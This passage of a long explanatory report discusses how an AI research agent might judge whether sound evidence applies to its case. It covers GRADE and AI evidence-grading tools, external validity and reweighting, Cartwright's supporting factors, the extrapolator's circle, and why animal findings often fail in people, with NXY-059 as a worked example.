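The GRADE Working Group is building its own tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool applies explicit decision rules for each reason to rate down, while people stay in charge of the result. The rules are drawn from official guidance and checked by GRADE experts. A first version exists, but the developers are still evaluating its rules and interface, and plan to add generative AI later. Starting with rules fits the evidence from Kamso and colleagues, and leaves the hardest inputs,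 especially risk of bias, to people for now. Guyatt, who has a stake in how others apply the method, wrote in *GRADE Meets AI* (2026) that no existing AI tool was trustworthy, affordable and easy enough to use for widespread adoption.

In July 2026 OpenEvidence, a medical search company whose service hundreds of thousands of US doctors use, launched EvidenceGrade, which attaches a letter to the company's AI-written answers. OpenEvidence (2026) says the method builds on GRADE and complements formal reviews, which exist for only a fraction of doctors' questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*, the system first checks whether it can grade a question, then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. An A means support from the best study designs achievable for the question, a B means moderate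 evidence, a C limited and a D minimal. A U means the system could not assign a grade.

These letters do not correspond to GRADE's four levels. An A can come from a well-conducted cohort study, which would start at low certainty under GRADE, or from a guideline's strong recommendation, which depends on more than certainty. "Best achievable" is also a relative standard, so an answer to a question that nobody can study well might still earn a high letter. The description mentions no threshold. The letter also applies to a whole answer, whereas GRADE requires a rating for each outcome, so a doctor who sees an A on an answer about a drug's benefits and harms cannot tell whether the evidence on both is equally strong.

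OpenEvidence's launch announcement gives no figures for how often its letter grades agree with those of trained raters, and no independent test of the grades seems to have been published. iatroX, a competitor with an interest in finding fault, proposes sensible criteria for one in *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?*, including comparing the grades with those of several GRADE-trained reviewers, outcome by outcome, and checking whether doctors who see an A stop reading the sources. The closest outside evidence concerns OpenEvidence's answers. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that its errors about medications included a dangerously high dose and misread research. Grading a study correctly does not protect the reader if the answer misreports what the study found.

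If the foundation's agent used such a scale, it would give its eight mouse experiments a D, the level for preclinical data, no matter how well they were done. A GRADE rating would at least reflect their quality.

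## Whether a finding holds in the case at hand

Even if the foundation's eight mouse experiments had no flaws, the agent would still have to work out what they imply for people. That depends on their external validity.

A study is externally valid for a case if the effect it measured is the effect that would occur in that case. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, quote two standard definitions. Charles Manski's requires that outcomes in the study's treated group have the same distribution as outcomes in an actual programme. Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley define external validity as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect can be generalised to. On both definitions, external validity depends on the case as well as the study. An agent therefore can't store it as a single score for each page, because a page may be a good guide to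 only some questions.

A correct finding can still mislead, as a trial of heart drugs shows. Patients who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats seemed sensible. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (Berzuini and Bernardinelli, 2026) describes how the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, but more patients died on them than on a placebo. A flawless study that counted only heartbeats would have correctly concluded that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but doctors who relied on it would have harmed their patients.

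### Four kinds of mismatch

Reviewers who use GRADE check whether the studies match the question in population, intervention, comparison and outcome. They call a mismatch indirectness. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, advise reviewers to judge how likely each mismatch is to change the size of the effect substantially. The more likely that is, the stronger the case for lowering the certainty rating, usually by one level and sometimes by two.

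Populations can change after a trial ends. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that two antibody treatments for covid-19, sotrovimab and a combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then arrived with a different spike protein, to which the antibodies bind, and laboratory tests showed that they neutralised it much less well. Nobody had run a trial in patients with the new variant, so an agent that retrieved only the existing trials would have found no reason to doubt them. The guideline panel nevertheless concluded that those trials had become very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the antibodies.

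The panel relied on knowledge of how the antibodies work. Under GRADE, such knowledge cannot directly raise a rating, but here it was enough to undermine good trials. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have to reason from mechanisms when there are no data on whether an effect differs between two groups, and that such reasoning is less secure than direct evidence.

Indirect evidence can also give more certainty than direct evidence. Patients on dialysis who need a new heart valve can have a mechanical one, which requires long-term blood-thinning drugs, or one made from animal tissue, which does not. Studies that compared the two valves in these patients gave very low certainty about which causes more bleeding, so the reviewers pooled five randomised trials of warfarin, a blood thinner, against placebo in other kinds of patients. Warfarin multiplied the rate of bleeding by 2.99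 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). After lowering the rating for the difference in patients, the reviewers still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves cause more bleeding.

The 2.99 is a relative effect, so it may hold for dialysis patients even though the number of extra bleeds does not. An agent that uses it also needs the usual bleeding rate in those patients to estimate how many extra bleeds to expect.

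The intervention a trial assigns can differ from the one people receive. A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden invited some of its more than 84,000 participants to have a colonoscopy, and the share of those invited who had one ranged from 33% in Poland to over 60% in Norway. The invitation lowered the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. That is direct evidence for a health minister considering a screening programme, but only indirect evidence for someone deciding whether to be screened. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that those who had the procedure lowered their risk by 45%, although comparing people by what they chose to do brings back some of the bias that randomisation removes.

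A summary that says a drug "worked" often leaves out what it was compared with. Eight trials compared newer antipsychotic drugs with haloperidol at 20 mg a day, well above the recommended dose, which exaggerated the new drugs' advantage in side effects. Seven of 49 trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, began enrolling patients into a control treatment after another trial had shown it to be inferior. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven.

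Outcomes are the biggest problem when a study measures a surrogate instead of what patients care about. Early trials of new drugs for kidney failure, for example, measured calcium and phosphate in the blood rather than fractures and heart attacks. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the evidence rating by two levels for such a remote surrogate, and perhaps by one for bone density, which predicts fractures better.

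| Mismatch | Example | How likely it is to justify a lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Studies in adults, question about children | Low |
| Intervention | Many patients stopped taking the drug | Intermediate |
| Comparison | Placebo, although an effective treatment exists | Substantial for new drugs |
| Outcome | Bone density instead of fractures | High |

Guyatt and colleagues consider differences between patients, such as age or country, the least likely of the four mismatches to matter, even though people often object to studies on these grounds. Their reason is that treatments seldom have different relative effects in different groups. By contrast, drugs that improve a surrogate have often disappointed when later trials measured what patients care about. An agent should therefore put more effort into checking what a study measured than into checking how closely the patients'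 ages match. But Guyatt and colleagues based their judgment on comparisons among people, so it is no reason to dismiss the difference between mice and people.

### Reweighting a result

GRADE tells reviewers to judge whether an effect would differ, but it doesn't provide a formula for the effect in the new population. Pearl and Bareinboim do, for cases where the relevant differences are known. Their example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at any given age in both cities, then

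P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group and the asterisk marks New York. The expression do(x) means that everyone receives treatment x, as in an experiment, rather than choosing it. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then adds the weighted results for all age groups.

Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in patients under 60 and by 5 points in older ones. If 80% of the trial's patients are under 60, the trial finds an average gain of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. In a city where only 30% of patients are under 60, the expected gain is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points. The trial's average is correct for its own mix of patients, but an agent that applied the 17-point figure to the city would expect nearly twice the true benefit.

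Reweighting by the wrong variable can make a correct figure wrong. Suppose the trial recorded each patient's fluency in the local language instead of age, and fluency has no influence on recovery. In the trial city, a quarter of the younger patients and all of the older ones are fluent, so 40% of all patients are fluent. Half of the fluent patients are older, so the drug appears to add 12.5 points among the fluent and 20 among the rest. A second city has the same mix of ages, but its younger patients learn the language sooner and 80% of all patients are fluent. Reweighting by fluency gives 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 points, although the true gain is still 17. Without data on age, the agent can't tell from the figures whether to reweight and has to know why the two cities differ in fluency.

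A surrogate needs another formula because the treatment changes the surrogate's value. If z is a patient's cholesterol after taking a drug, the weights must reflect how cholesterol is distributed among people in the new population who take the drug, not across the whole population.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent these differences in a selection diagram. It shows which variables influence which others and marks every variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. They call an effect transportable if the diagram, the trial's results and observational data from the new population together determine it uniquely, and they give rules for deriving the formula for it. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that the two populations are alike in that respect, and if every variable needs a marker, the trial's results don't help determine the effect in the new population.

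The method's main weakness is that someone has to justify the missing markers. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, criticises the simpler reweighting methods that economists use, which adjust for how common a characteristic is but assume that it has the same effect everywhere. Extra lessons might increase the benefit of schooling in one place, by helping pupils review what they learned in class, and reduce it in another, where pupils who need them are stigmatised. Adjusting for the number of pupils who take extra lessons would then move the estimate in the wrong direction. Reweighting also can't help the foundation, because it only recombines groups in the study, and no subgroup of mice represents people.

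### Supporting factors

In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Nancy Cartwright (2012) separates the claim that a policy works somewhere from the claims that it works in general and that it will work for us. A good trial can establish that a policy worked somewhere, but not that it will work for us, because a policy is rarely enough by itself. It needs supporting factors to have its effect, as a dropped match needs dry tinder to start a fire.

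In Cartwright's equation for a study population, each person's outcome is a baseline, plus b times the treatment, plus the contribution of other causes. The value of b depends on that person's supporting factors, and a trial measures only its average. Suppose a programme improves a child's nutrition by 10 points in households with all the supporting factors and has no effect in other households. If 80% of households in the study have them, the average gain is 8 points. If 10% of households in a new place have them, the average gain there is 1 point, even though the programme works in the same way.

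Cartwright's main case is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught pregnant mothers how to feed their children better and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell significantly, and the World Bank's evaluators attributed half to three quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes. Bangladesh then copied the Tamil Nadu programme. After six years, according to Save the Children, malnutrition was as common in the programme's areas as elsewhere, although carers there knew more about looking after children.

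Some families gave the child the programme's food and passed the child's usual share to someone else, so the food replaced meals instead of adding to them. In rural Bangladesh, men also did the shopping, and in many joint households the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so the programme had taught people who did not control the food. Children in both India and Bangladesh may well do better when the person in charge of their food knows about nutrition and has more food to give, but in Bangladesh that person was often not the mother.

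An agent that compared the two settings using GRADE's four headings could easily have missed this, because the mothers, the food, the lessons and the outcome would all have seemed to match. More trials from India would not have helped. Cartwright reports that the evaluator Howard White learned of the mother-in-law's role from the anthropological literature, which a search for evidence on nutrition programmes might miss.

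Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, turn the argument into a procedure. They break a policy into causal steps and ask what each step requires, what could derail it and what would protect it. In their example, a tax on sugary drinks is meant to raise prices and so reduce sales. For this to work, shoppers must notice the higher price and mind it more than they enjoy the drink. In Barbados, which introduced the tax as a health measure, the price rise could also remind shoppers of the health warnings, but only if they connected it with the tax. Manufacturers weakened the link between the tax and prices by finding cheaper ways to make the drinks, so they did not need to raise prices as much. An agent could use such a list to plan its searches, since each item is a factual question about the new place.

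The main practical objection is that the list can grow without end. Guyatt and colleagues' view that population differences seldom matter also suggests that many drug results carry over without such a list. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the supporting factors for a drug are mostly parts of the body that nearly every patient has, whereas a nutrition programme depends on who does the shopping. Cartwright (2011) makes a similar distinction: the result of one good experiment on the charge of an electron holds for all electrons, but many causal connections depend on their surroundings. So an agent should ask for more local evidence when an effect depends on institutions or habits than when it depends on human biology.

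### The extrapolator's circle

If a compound works in mice by blocking a certain enzyme, and the same enzyme drives the disease in people, that shared mechanism is a reason to expect the compound to help people too. But to be sure that the whole chain from compound to recovery operates in people, someone would have to establish that the compound leads to recovery in people, which would make the mouse experiments unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle, because one must already know the target to know that the model resembles it. He builds on an objection that Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised in 1996.

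Steel answered in 2008 that researchers don't need to compare every link in a mechanism. *Models and mechanisms* also proposes this approach, called comparative process tracing, to justify inferences from animals to people despite their differences. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare animals and people only where they are likely to differ, preferably at a late stage through which any effect must pass. If the animal and the human look alike at that stage, earlier differences can't have blocked the effect.

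Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species, though much more readily in some than in others. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. In Khosrowi's account, the toxin acts through a chain of five intermediate stages, and the species are most likely to differ at the third and fifth. Because every effect must pass through the fifth stage, experiments on human cells could show whether the toxin's effect gets that far, without tracing the rest of the chain in people.

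The philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether this escaped the circle. Khosrowi objects that it works better for explaining the past than for predicting the future. People had already been exposed to aflatoxin and developed cancer, so there were human data to compare. No such data exist for a new policy. If nobody in a region has received a free bed net, no statistics from that region can show whether people will sleep under the nets or fish with them. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking residents what they would do with a net, while allowing that their answers may be wrong.

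The foundation's compound falls between these cases. Nobody has taken it, but laboratories can test it on human cells. Such a test could be useful without settling whether the compound helps people, because partial knowledge of the target can still change a probability. The circle is a serious problem only for someone who demands certainty that the two mechanisms match.

### From mice to people

The agent can now connect its belief about mice to its decision about people. Suppose that a compound of this kind helps people with probability 20% if it works in mice and 2% if it does not. These two figures are invented, like the rest of the example. Real success rates vary with the disease and the kind of experiment. Then

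P(helps people) = 0.20 × P(works in mice) + 0.02 × (1 − P(works in mice))

The compound has a 20% chance of helping people if it works in mice and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Before the search, the probability that it works in mice was 10%, so the probability that it helps people was 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 3.8%. One report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the probability for mice to 31%, which raised the probability for people to 0.20 × 0.308 + 0.02 × 0.692, or 7.5%.

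| Independent mouse reports | Works in mice | Helps people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 31% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 64% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 17.8% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | just under 20% |

No number of mouse studies can push the last column above 20%, because even a compound that certainly works in mice has only a one-in-five chance of helping people. As evidence that the compound helps people, a single mouse report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, not 4, and all possible mouse reports together have a ratio of at most 6.3. An agent that treats the eight pages as eight direct reports about people will end up almost certain that the compound helps them, when it probably doesn't.

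The calculation assumes that the reports bear on people only through what they show about mice. Once the agent knows whether the compound works in mice, in other words, the reports tell it nothing more about people:

P(helps people | works in mice, reports) = P(helps people | works in mice)

The assumption fails if one of the pages also describes an experiment on human tissue. It can also fail because "works in mice" leaves out relevant details. A compound that cures old, sick animals of several species may be more promising than one that slightly helps young mice of a single strain. For Cartwright, a string of successes supports a prediction about a new setting only if the cases are many and varied and there is a reason to think the result carries over. Varied experiments could therefore justify raising the 20%, but repeating the same experiment could not.

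Evidence from the target can raise the probability above this ceiling. Suppose that, among compounds that work in mice, a test on human cells comes out positive for 90% of those that later help people and 40% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the agent is already certain about mice, a positive result multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 2.25, which raises the probability from 20% to 36%. More pages about mice could not raise it, even though each of the eight pages has a higher likelihood ratio than this test. An agent that has found two or three independent mouse studies should therefore start searching for evidence from human cells, related drugs in people and the disease's mechanism.

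### A fix for another version

Agents meet the same problem every day in software, where a page may correctly describe a fix for one version of a program while the agent is working on another. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair how a project loaded its test data. The project's files specified an old version of Django, a framework for building websites in Python, but the agent did not check the version first. It assumed that a setting from a newer version applied, searched for evidence based on that assumption, and wrote code in a form the older version did not expect. This could have happened even if the newer version's documentation was entirely correct.

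The old version's documentation may be incomplete. *LibEvoBench* (2026), a test of whether models know which functions exist in which version of a Python library, found that PyTorch had included a component called Size from the start, but its official documentation did not list Size until version 2.4, in July 2024. *LibEvoBench* therefore also installed each version and inspected its contents.

A project's own instructions can also be out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents follow old instruction files even when the existing code contradicts them. Its remedy is to add one sentence telling the agent to follow the conventions in the code and report every inconsistency it finds. With that sentence, two coding agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs, though any conflicts they missed would not count against this result.

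The extrapolator's circle is a minor problem here because an agent can read the installed version in a second and run the project's tests in minutes. It can learn about the target directly and use the retrieved page only as a suggestion. The foundation can't test its target as easily, because the direct test is the human trial it is being asked to fund.

### Whether agents notice the mismatch

Few studies have tested whether agents notice that a true finding does not apply. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave search agents accurate evidence about a slightly different question. For example, an agent asked which film officially won Best Picture finds a page about a different film that was first announced as the winner. The researchers rewrote 100 questions from each of four collections so that the answers changed, then added documents that correctly answered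 the rewritten questions to the material the agents could search.

Extra documents that answered a neighbouring question lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points across three models and four collections. On one collection of web-search questions, Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0%, and it gave the neighbouring question's answer 27% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 71.0%. The extra documents appeared in both models' search results in every run the researchers examined, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in 2. Gemini may have ruled out the documents because their snippets showed that they answered another question, or it may open fewer documents in general.

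True evidence about a nearby question can also help. With such evidence, Gemini's accuracy on the *BrowseComp-Plus* collection rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in one case it used the answer to the nearby question as a clue. A filter that removed every imperfect match would lose this benefit. It would also have kept the warfarin trials from the heart-valve reviewers.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's constraints fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports. This lowered the share of neighbouring answers from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the extra documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so other wrong answers must have replaced many of the neighbouring ones. The models tested are small or no longer new, and the mismatches were in facts such as dates and titles, which take less knowledge to spot than a trial's use of the wrong comparison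 treatment.

An agent can't tell whether a study's subjects match its case if the text it reads leaves out who they were. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in summaries written by models as in those written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though even the newest tested, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date. When an agent reads summaries or condenses its own notes during a long search, "improved survival in mice" can become "improves survival" before the agent judges whether the finding applies to people.

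Medical tests of agents come close to measuring whether agents check that a finding applies to the case at hand, but they do not measure it directly. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) had four open-weight agents search the medical literature to answer 65 questions from recent Cochrane reviews. The marking scheme includes a point for a caveat specific to the question, such as whether the finding applies to a certain subgroup or dose, but the first results leave this point out because physicians had not yet confirmed it. Gumus also excluded ten reviews because they used surrogate outcomes, so the test does not cover the mismatch that Guyatt and colleagues consider most likely to matter.

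Agents averaged 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1 when they could find the published review, and 0.32 to 0.57 when Gumus hid it and limited them to earlier studies. Without the review, an agent must decide for itself which studies fit the question, a task the review's authors had already done. This probably explains only part of the drop, because the agent must also find and combine the studies, and its scores without the review depended on how many steps it could take.

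This skill is also hard to measure because experts disagree about it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores matching evidence and applying it as separate stages. Kappa for agreement between individual physicians was 0.64 to 0.81 for matching and 0.48 to 0.69 for application. The sample of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers that the physicians graded met few of the criteria for matching.

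Developers are nevertheless beginning to automate this judgment. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for drafting clinical guidelines, rates indirectness by comparing each study's population, intervention, comparison and outcomes with those of the question. Two AI agents rate the certainty of the evidence in parallel, and human experts decide when the agents disagree. However, if both agents overlook the same mismatch, they agree, and no expert reviews it. Comparing the four parts would probably catch a mouse study offered as evidence about people, but it could miss a social difference such as the role of mothers-in-law in Bangladeshi households.

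A direct test would give agents sound studies that each differ from the question in one respect. It would need to include both differences that matter and ones that don't, such as a few years of age. Otherwise an agent could get full marks by objecting to every study it was given.

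## Why results in animals often fail in people

Drug researchers have made the same inference as the foundation, from animals to people, many hundreds of times. Their record could provide a better-supported figure than the invented 20% in the foundation's calculation, but published success rates differ widely because researchers count different things.

### From animal study to approval

In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, one of the broadest counts, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) took 367 therapies for 54 diseases from 122 systematic reviews. For each therapy, they looked up the first animal study, the first study in people and the first randomised trial, and checked whether US regulators had approved it or British or Swiss guidelines recommended it. Because development takes years, their main figures cover only the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years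 earlier.

| Stage | Share of the 281 therapies | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Any study in people | 50% | 50% |
| Randomised trial | 40% | 80% |
| Approval | 5% | 12.5% |

Most of the losses came before the first human study or after the first randomised trial. Approval rates also varied by field. About 1% of 166 therapies for circulatory diseases were approved, compared with three of 15 cancer therapies (20%). With so few cancer therapies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 45%.

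The paper's abstract also reports "86% concordance" between positive results in animal and clinical studies, which seems to contradict the 5%. Readers can easily take this to mean that 86% of therapies that work in animals also work in people. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies*, the biologist Lluís Montoliu described it as agreement in 86% of cases.

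For 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each, Ineichen and colleagues divided the share of human studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were positive. Pooled across therapies, this ratio was 0.86. Overall, 79% of the animal studies, 62% of the human studies and 50% of the randomised trials were positive.

A useless therapy could have just as high a ratio. If weak methods and selective publication made 80% of its animal studies and 70% of its small human studies positive, its ratio would be 0.875, and a regulator would still be right to reject it. Many early human studies are small and have no control group, and Ineichen and colleagues classified results by what each study's authors concluded, which may have been too favourable. The ratio and the approval rate can even rank fields in opposite orders. Circulatory diseases had a ratio of 0.88 and almost no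 approvals, while cancer had the highest approval rate and a ratio of 0.66, based on only three therapies.

### Why an approval rate is not a hit rate

The 5% is also not the probability that an animal finding is right, because Ineichen and colleagues counted therapies whether or not their animal results were positive. Yet *The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026), a review of 86 works that cite their paper, says that 5% of therapies that succeed in animals later gain approval. An agent that read only the review would repeat the mistake.

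Nobody had tried half of the therapies in people, so their animal results are unconfirmed rather than refuted. Other therapies stop for reasons unrelated to biology. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, noted that trials and approval are expensive and that a newer treatment can overtake one still in trials. In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that safety, efficacy and the way the body handles a drug account for about 77% of the reported reasons for clinical failure, which leaves almost a quarter for commercial and strategic reasons. Filipova works for a group that opposes animal experiments, and that group has little motive to exaggerate the commercial and strategic share.

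The success rate depends heavily on which therapies are counted. About 112 of the 281 therapies reached a randomised trial, and 14 gained approval. If 23% of the other 98 stopped for non-biological reasons, about 75 failed for biological ones, so 14 of 89 succeeded, or 16%. This figure is rough because it combines two different sets of drugs and some of the 98 may still be in development. But the foundation is deciding whether to pay for a human trial, so 16% is more relevant than 5%. It is also fairly close to the invented 20%.

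### Bias in animal experiments

Many animal findings are exaggerated before anyone tests them in people, often because the researchers did not randomise the animals or knew which ones had received the drug. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* describes a 2003 analysis by Bebarta and colleagues of 290 emergency medicine studies in animals or cells. The odds of a significant result were 5.2 times as high in studies that reported neither randomisation nor blinding as in studies that reported both. Even reported randomisation may be unreliable, since some researchers said in a survey that they had picked animals at random from the cage, and the easiest animal to catch may also be the sickest.

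Selective publication adds to the exaggeration. In *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*, Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010) estimated that it inflated the apparent benefit of stroke treatments in animals by about 30%. *Systematic reviews and meta-analysis of preclinical studies* explains their method, which used 525 publications on 16 treatments. The results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so a shortage of unfavourable ones suggests that some went unpublished. When the researchers added 200 imaginary studies to restore the balance, the average benefit fell from 30.1% to 23.3%. This correction is only an estimate, because small studies may also report larger effects for other reasons, such as poorer methods. But only 2% of the publications reported no significant effect, which is hard to explain without selective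 publication.

Selective publication distorts results more when samples are small. Suppose a drug reduces brain damage by 20%, and many laboratories each test it on eight treated and eight untreated animals. If damage varies between animals with a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of each result is 40 × √(2/8), or 20 points. A result counts as significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 20, or about 39%. Only one experiment in six would exceed that threshold. If journals published only those experiments, the average published benefit would be about 50%, two and a half times the true effect, even if every laboratory reported its data honestly. With 128 animals per group, nearly every experiment would be significant and the published average would be close to 20%.

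*A combined pre-clinical meta-analysis and randomized confirmatory trial approach* found this pattern of small studies in research on NOX2, an enzyme that some researchers hoped to block after a stroke. Only one study had enough animals to detect a 40% effect reliably, and it found no effect. The researchers who did the meta-analysis had also run that study, so they had some stake in the comparison.

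### Failures without a change of species

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 prominent papers to test whether their findings held. It completed only 50, from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). One obstacle was that the data needed to calculate the size of the original effect were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments.

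*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of repeating experiments on 158 effects. Where the original experiment had found an effect, the median effect in the repeats was 85% smaller. These positive findings held up on most of five criteria in 40% of cases, compared with 80% for findings of no effect. The repeats used the same kinds of cells and mice as the originals, so species differences can't explain the failures. Some repeats may have failed because the original papers left out a necessary detail, but an effect that depends on an unreported detail is also a poor basis for a human trial.

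Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that picks which treatments to test in people. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology suggests that this machine produces many false positives. Its false negatives are harder to measure, because researchers seldom give people a treatment that failed in animals. An agent that became very sceptical of animal studies would therefore avoid some bad trials but miss an unknown number of useful treatments.

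### Differences between animals and patients

Some findings that are correct in animals don't hold in people. Ineichen and colleagues summarise reviews that give several examples. In experiments on cardiac arrest, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, whereas patients in trials received them after about 19.4 minutes. The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab worked in both animals and people, but animal studies missed a severe side effect because the virus that causes it does not occur in rodents. A virus engineered to attack tumours shrank them in 80 to 100% of animals but in at most 24% of patients.

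A drop in benefit between animal studies and human trials doesn't measure the difference between species alone, because the quality of the studies usually changes too. In a comparison of 37 stroke treatments, the apparent benefit shrank between animal studies and early human trials, then again between early and large human trials. The second drop cannot be due to species, since both kinds of trial used people.

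Sueur argues that bias can't be the main problem, because more rigorous animal studies find smaller effects instead of predicting human results better. But removing bias should shrink exaggerated effects whether or not animals are good models for people. To tell whether the main problem is bias or the animal models themselves, researchers would have to check whether the smaller estimates from rigorous studies predict human results better.

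### The case of NXY-059

The stroke drug NXY-059 shows how these causes combine. It traps free radicals, reactive molecules that can damage brain tissue when a stroke cuts off its blood supply. Between 1999 and 2005, researchers published 11 studies of the drug in mice, rats, rabbits and marmosets. Together, the studies met all the standards that academics and drug companies had drawn up in 1999. These called for randomised and blinded experiments, and for tests in both sexes, in primates and in more than one laboratory.

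The first large human trial, SAINT I, involved about 1,700 patients and reported in 2006 that the drug slightly reduced disability. A later analysis of its data also suggested that the drug prevented bleeding in the brain among patients who had received a clot-dissolving treatment. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (Shuaib, Lees and colleagues, 2007) reports the second trial, SAINT II, which tested both findings in 3,306 patients. Disability was no lower in the treated group, with an odds ratio of 0.94 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.06. Death rates were equal, and the trial found no protection against bleeding.

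*Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* (Macleod, van der Worp and colleagues, 2008) pooled the nine publications of animal studies that measured the volume of dead brain tissue, which covered 408 animals. NXY-059 reduced that volume by an average of 43.3%, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on how researchers had done the experiments.

| Feature of the study | With the feature | Without it |
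|---|---|---|
| Reported random assignment | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Concealed which animals would get the drug | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Used rats with high blood pressure | 17.6% | 47.8% |

Only three of the nine publications reported randomisation, and only two reported randomisation, concealment and blinded assessment together. This wasn't apparent from the list of standards because different studies could meet different standards, with one using primates, another using female animals and a third using blinding. With so few publications, the studies that randomised may also be the ones that used less healthy animals, so readers can't use the table to separate the effect of randomisation from that of animal health.

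The patients also differed from the animals. In SAINT II, 77% had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals. Patients waited an average of 228 minutes for treatment, while the median in the animal studies was 145. The main outcome in most animal studies was the amount of dead tissue, but the trial measured how disabled people were after 90 days.

### What a careful reader could have known

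All 11 animal studies were in print before SAINT I reported. A reader could have counted how many described randomisation and seen that those studies found less than half the benefit that the others did. Two papers on rabbits, from 2002 and 2004, had found no improvement in behaviour when treatment began three or six hours after the blockage, yet the trials accepted patients up to six hours after their symptoms began. *Pooling of Animal Experimental Data Reveals Influence of Study Design* (2004) had already pooled such studies to show the effects of study design and publication bias for nicotinamide, another candidate stroke drug.

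Unpublished results were harder to find. Macleod and colleagues knew of neutral or negative data on NXY-059 that researchers had submitted to journals but that had never been published. Still, the drug may well have had a real effect in animals, because the pooled animal data showed less brain damage when treatment began within three hours, even with four unpublished studies included.

SAINT I also provided direct evidence from people. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of finding one by luck, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. A careful reader who had put the drug's chances at 10% after seeing the animal studies would have raised that to 64%, or less because the benefit was small and appeared on only one of the trial's main measures. A second trial was therefore reasonable, although success was far from assured. That trial, SAINT II, failed,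 but its failure is limited evidence about the underlying idea. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* concludes that SAINT II ruled out a benefit from this molecule at this dose and time in these patients, but did not show that free radicals are irrelevant to stroke.

### What an agent could check

An agent can start with a base rate, the share of similar inferences that turned out right, as long as the rate comes from a group that fits its question. *Prof Benchie and Dr Athena* reports Dan Hackam's follow-up of 76 highly cited animal findings, of which randomised human trials confirmed 37% and contradicted 18%. The other 45% had no such trial, so 67% of the tested findings were confirmed. Highly cited findings are probably better than average, and researchers choose the most promising ones to test.

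Recent figures for one field are much lower. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined treatments for acute injuries in small rodents. Of 83 drugs that went on to human trials, three were new drugs approved for the same injury, and another four succeeded with qualifications. A further 29 had approval for some other condition. An agent that searched for "approved" without specifying the condition would get a success rate several times too high.

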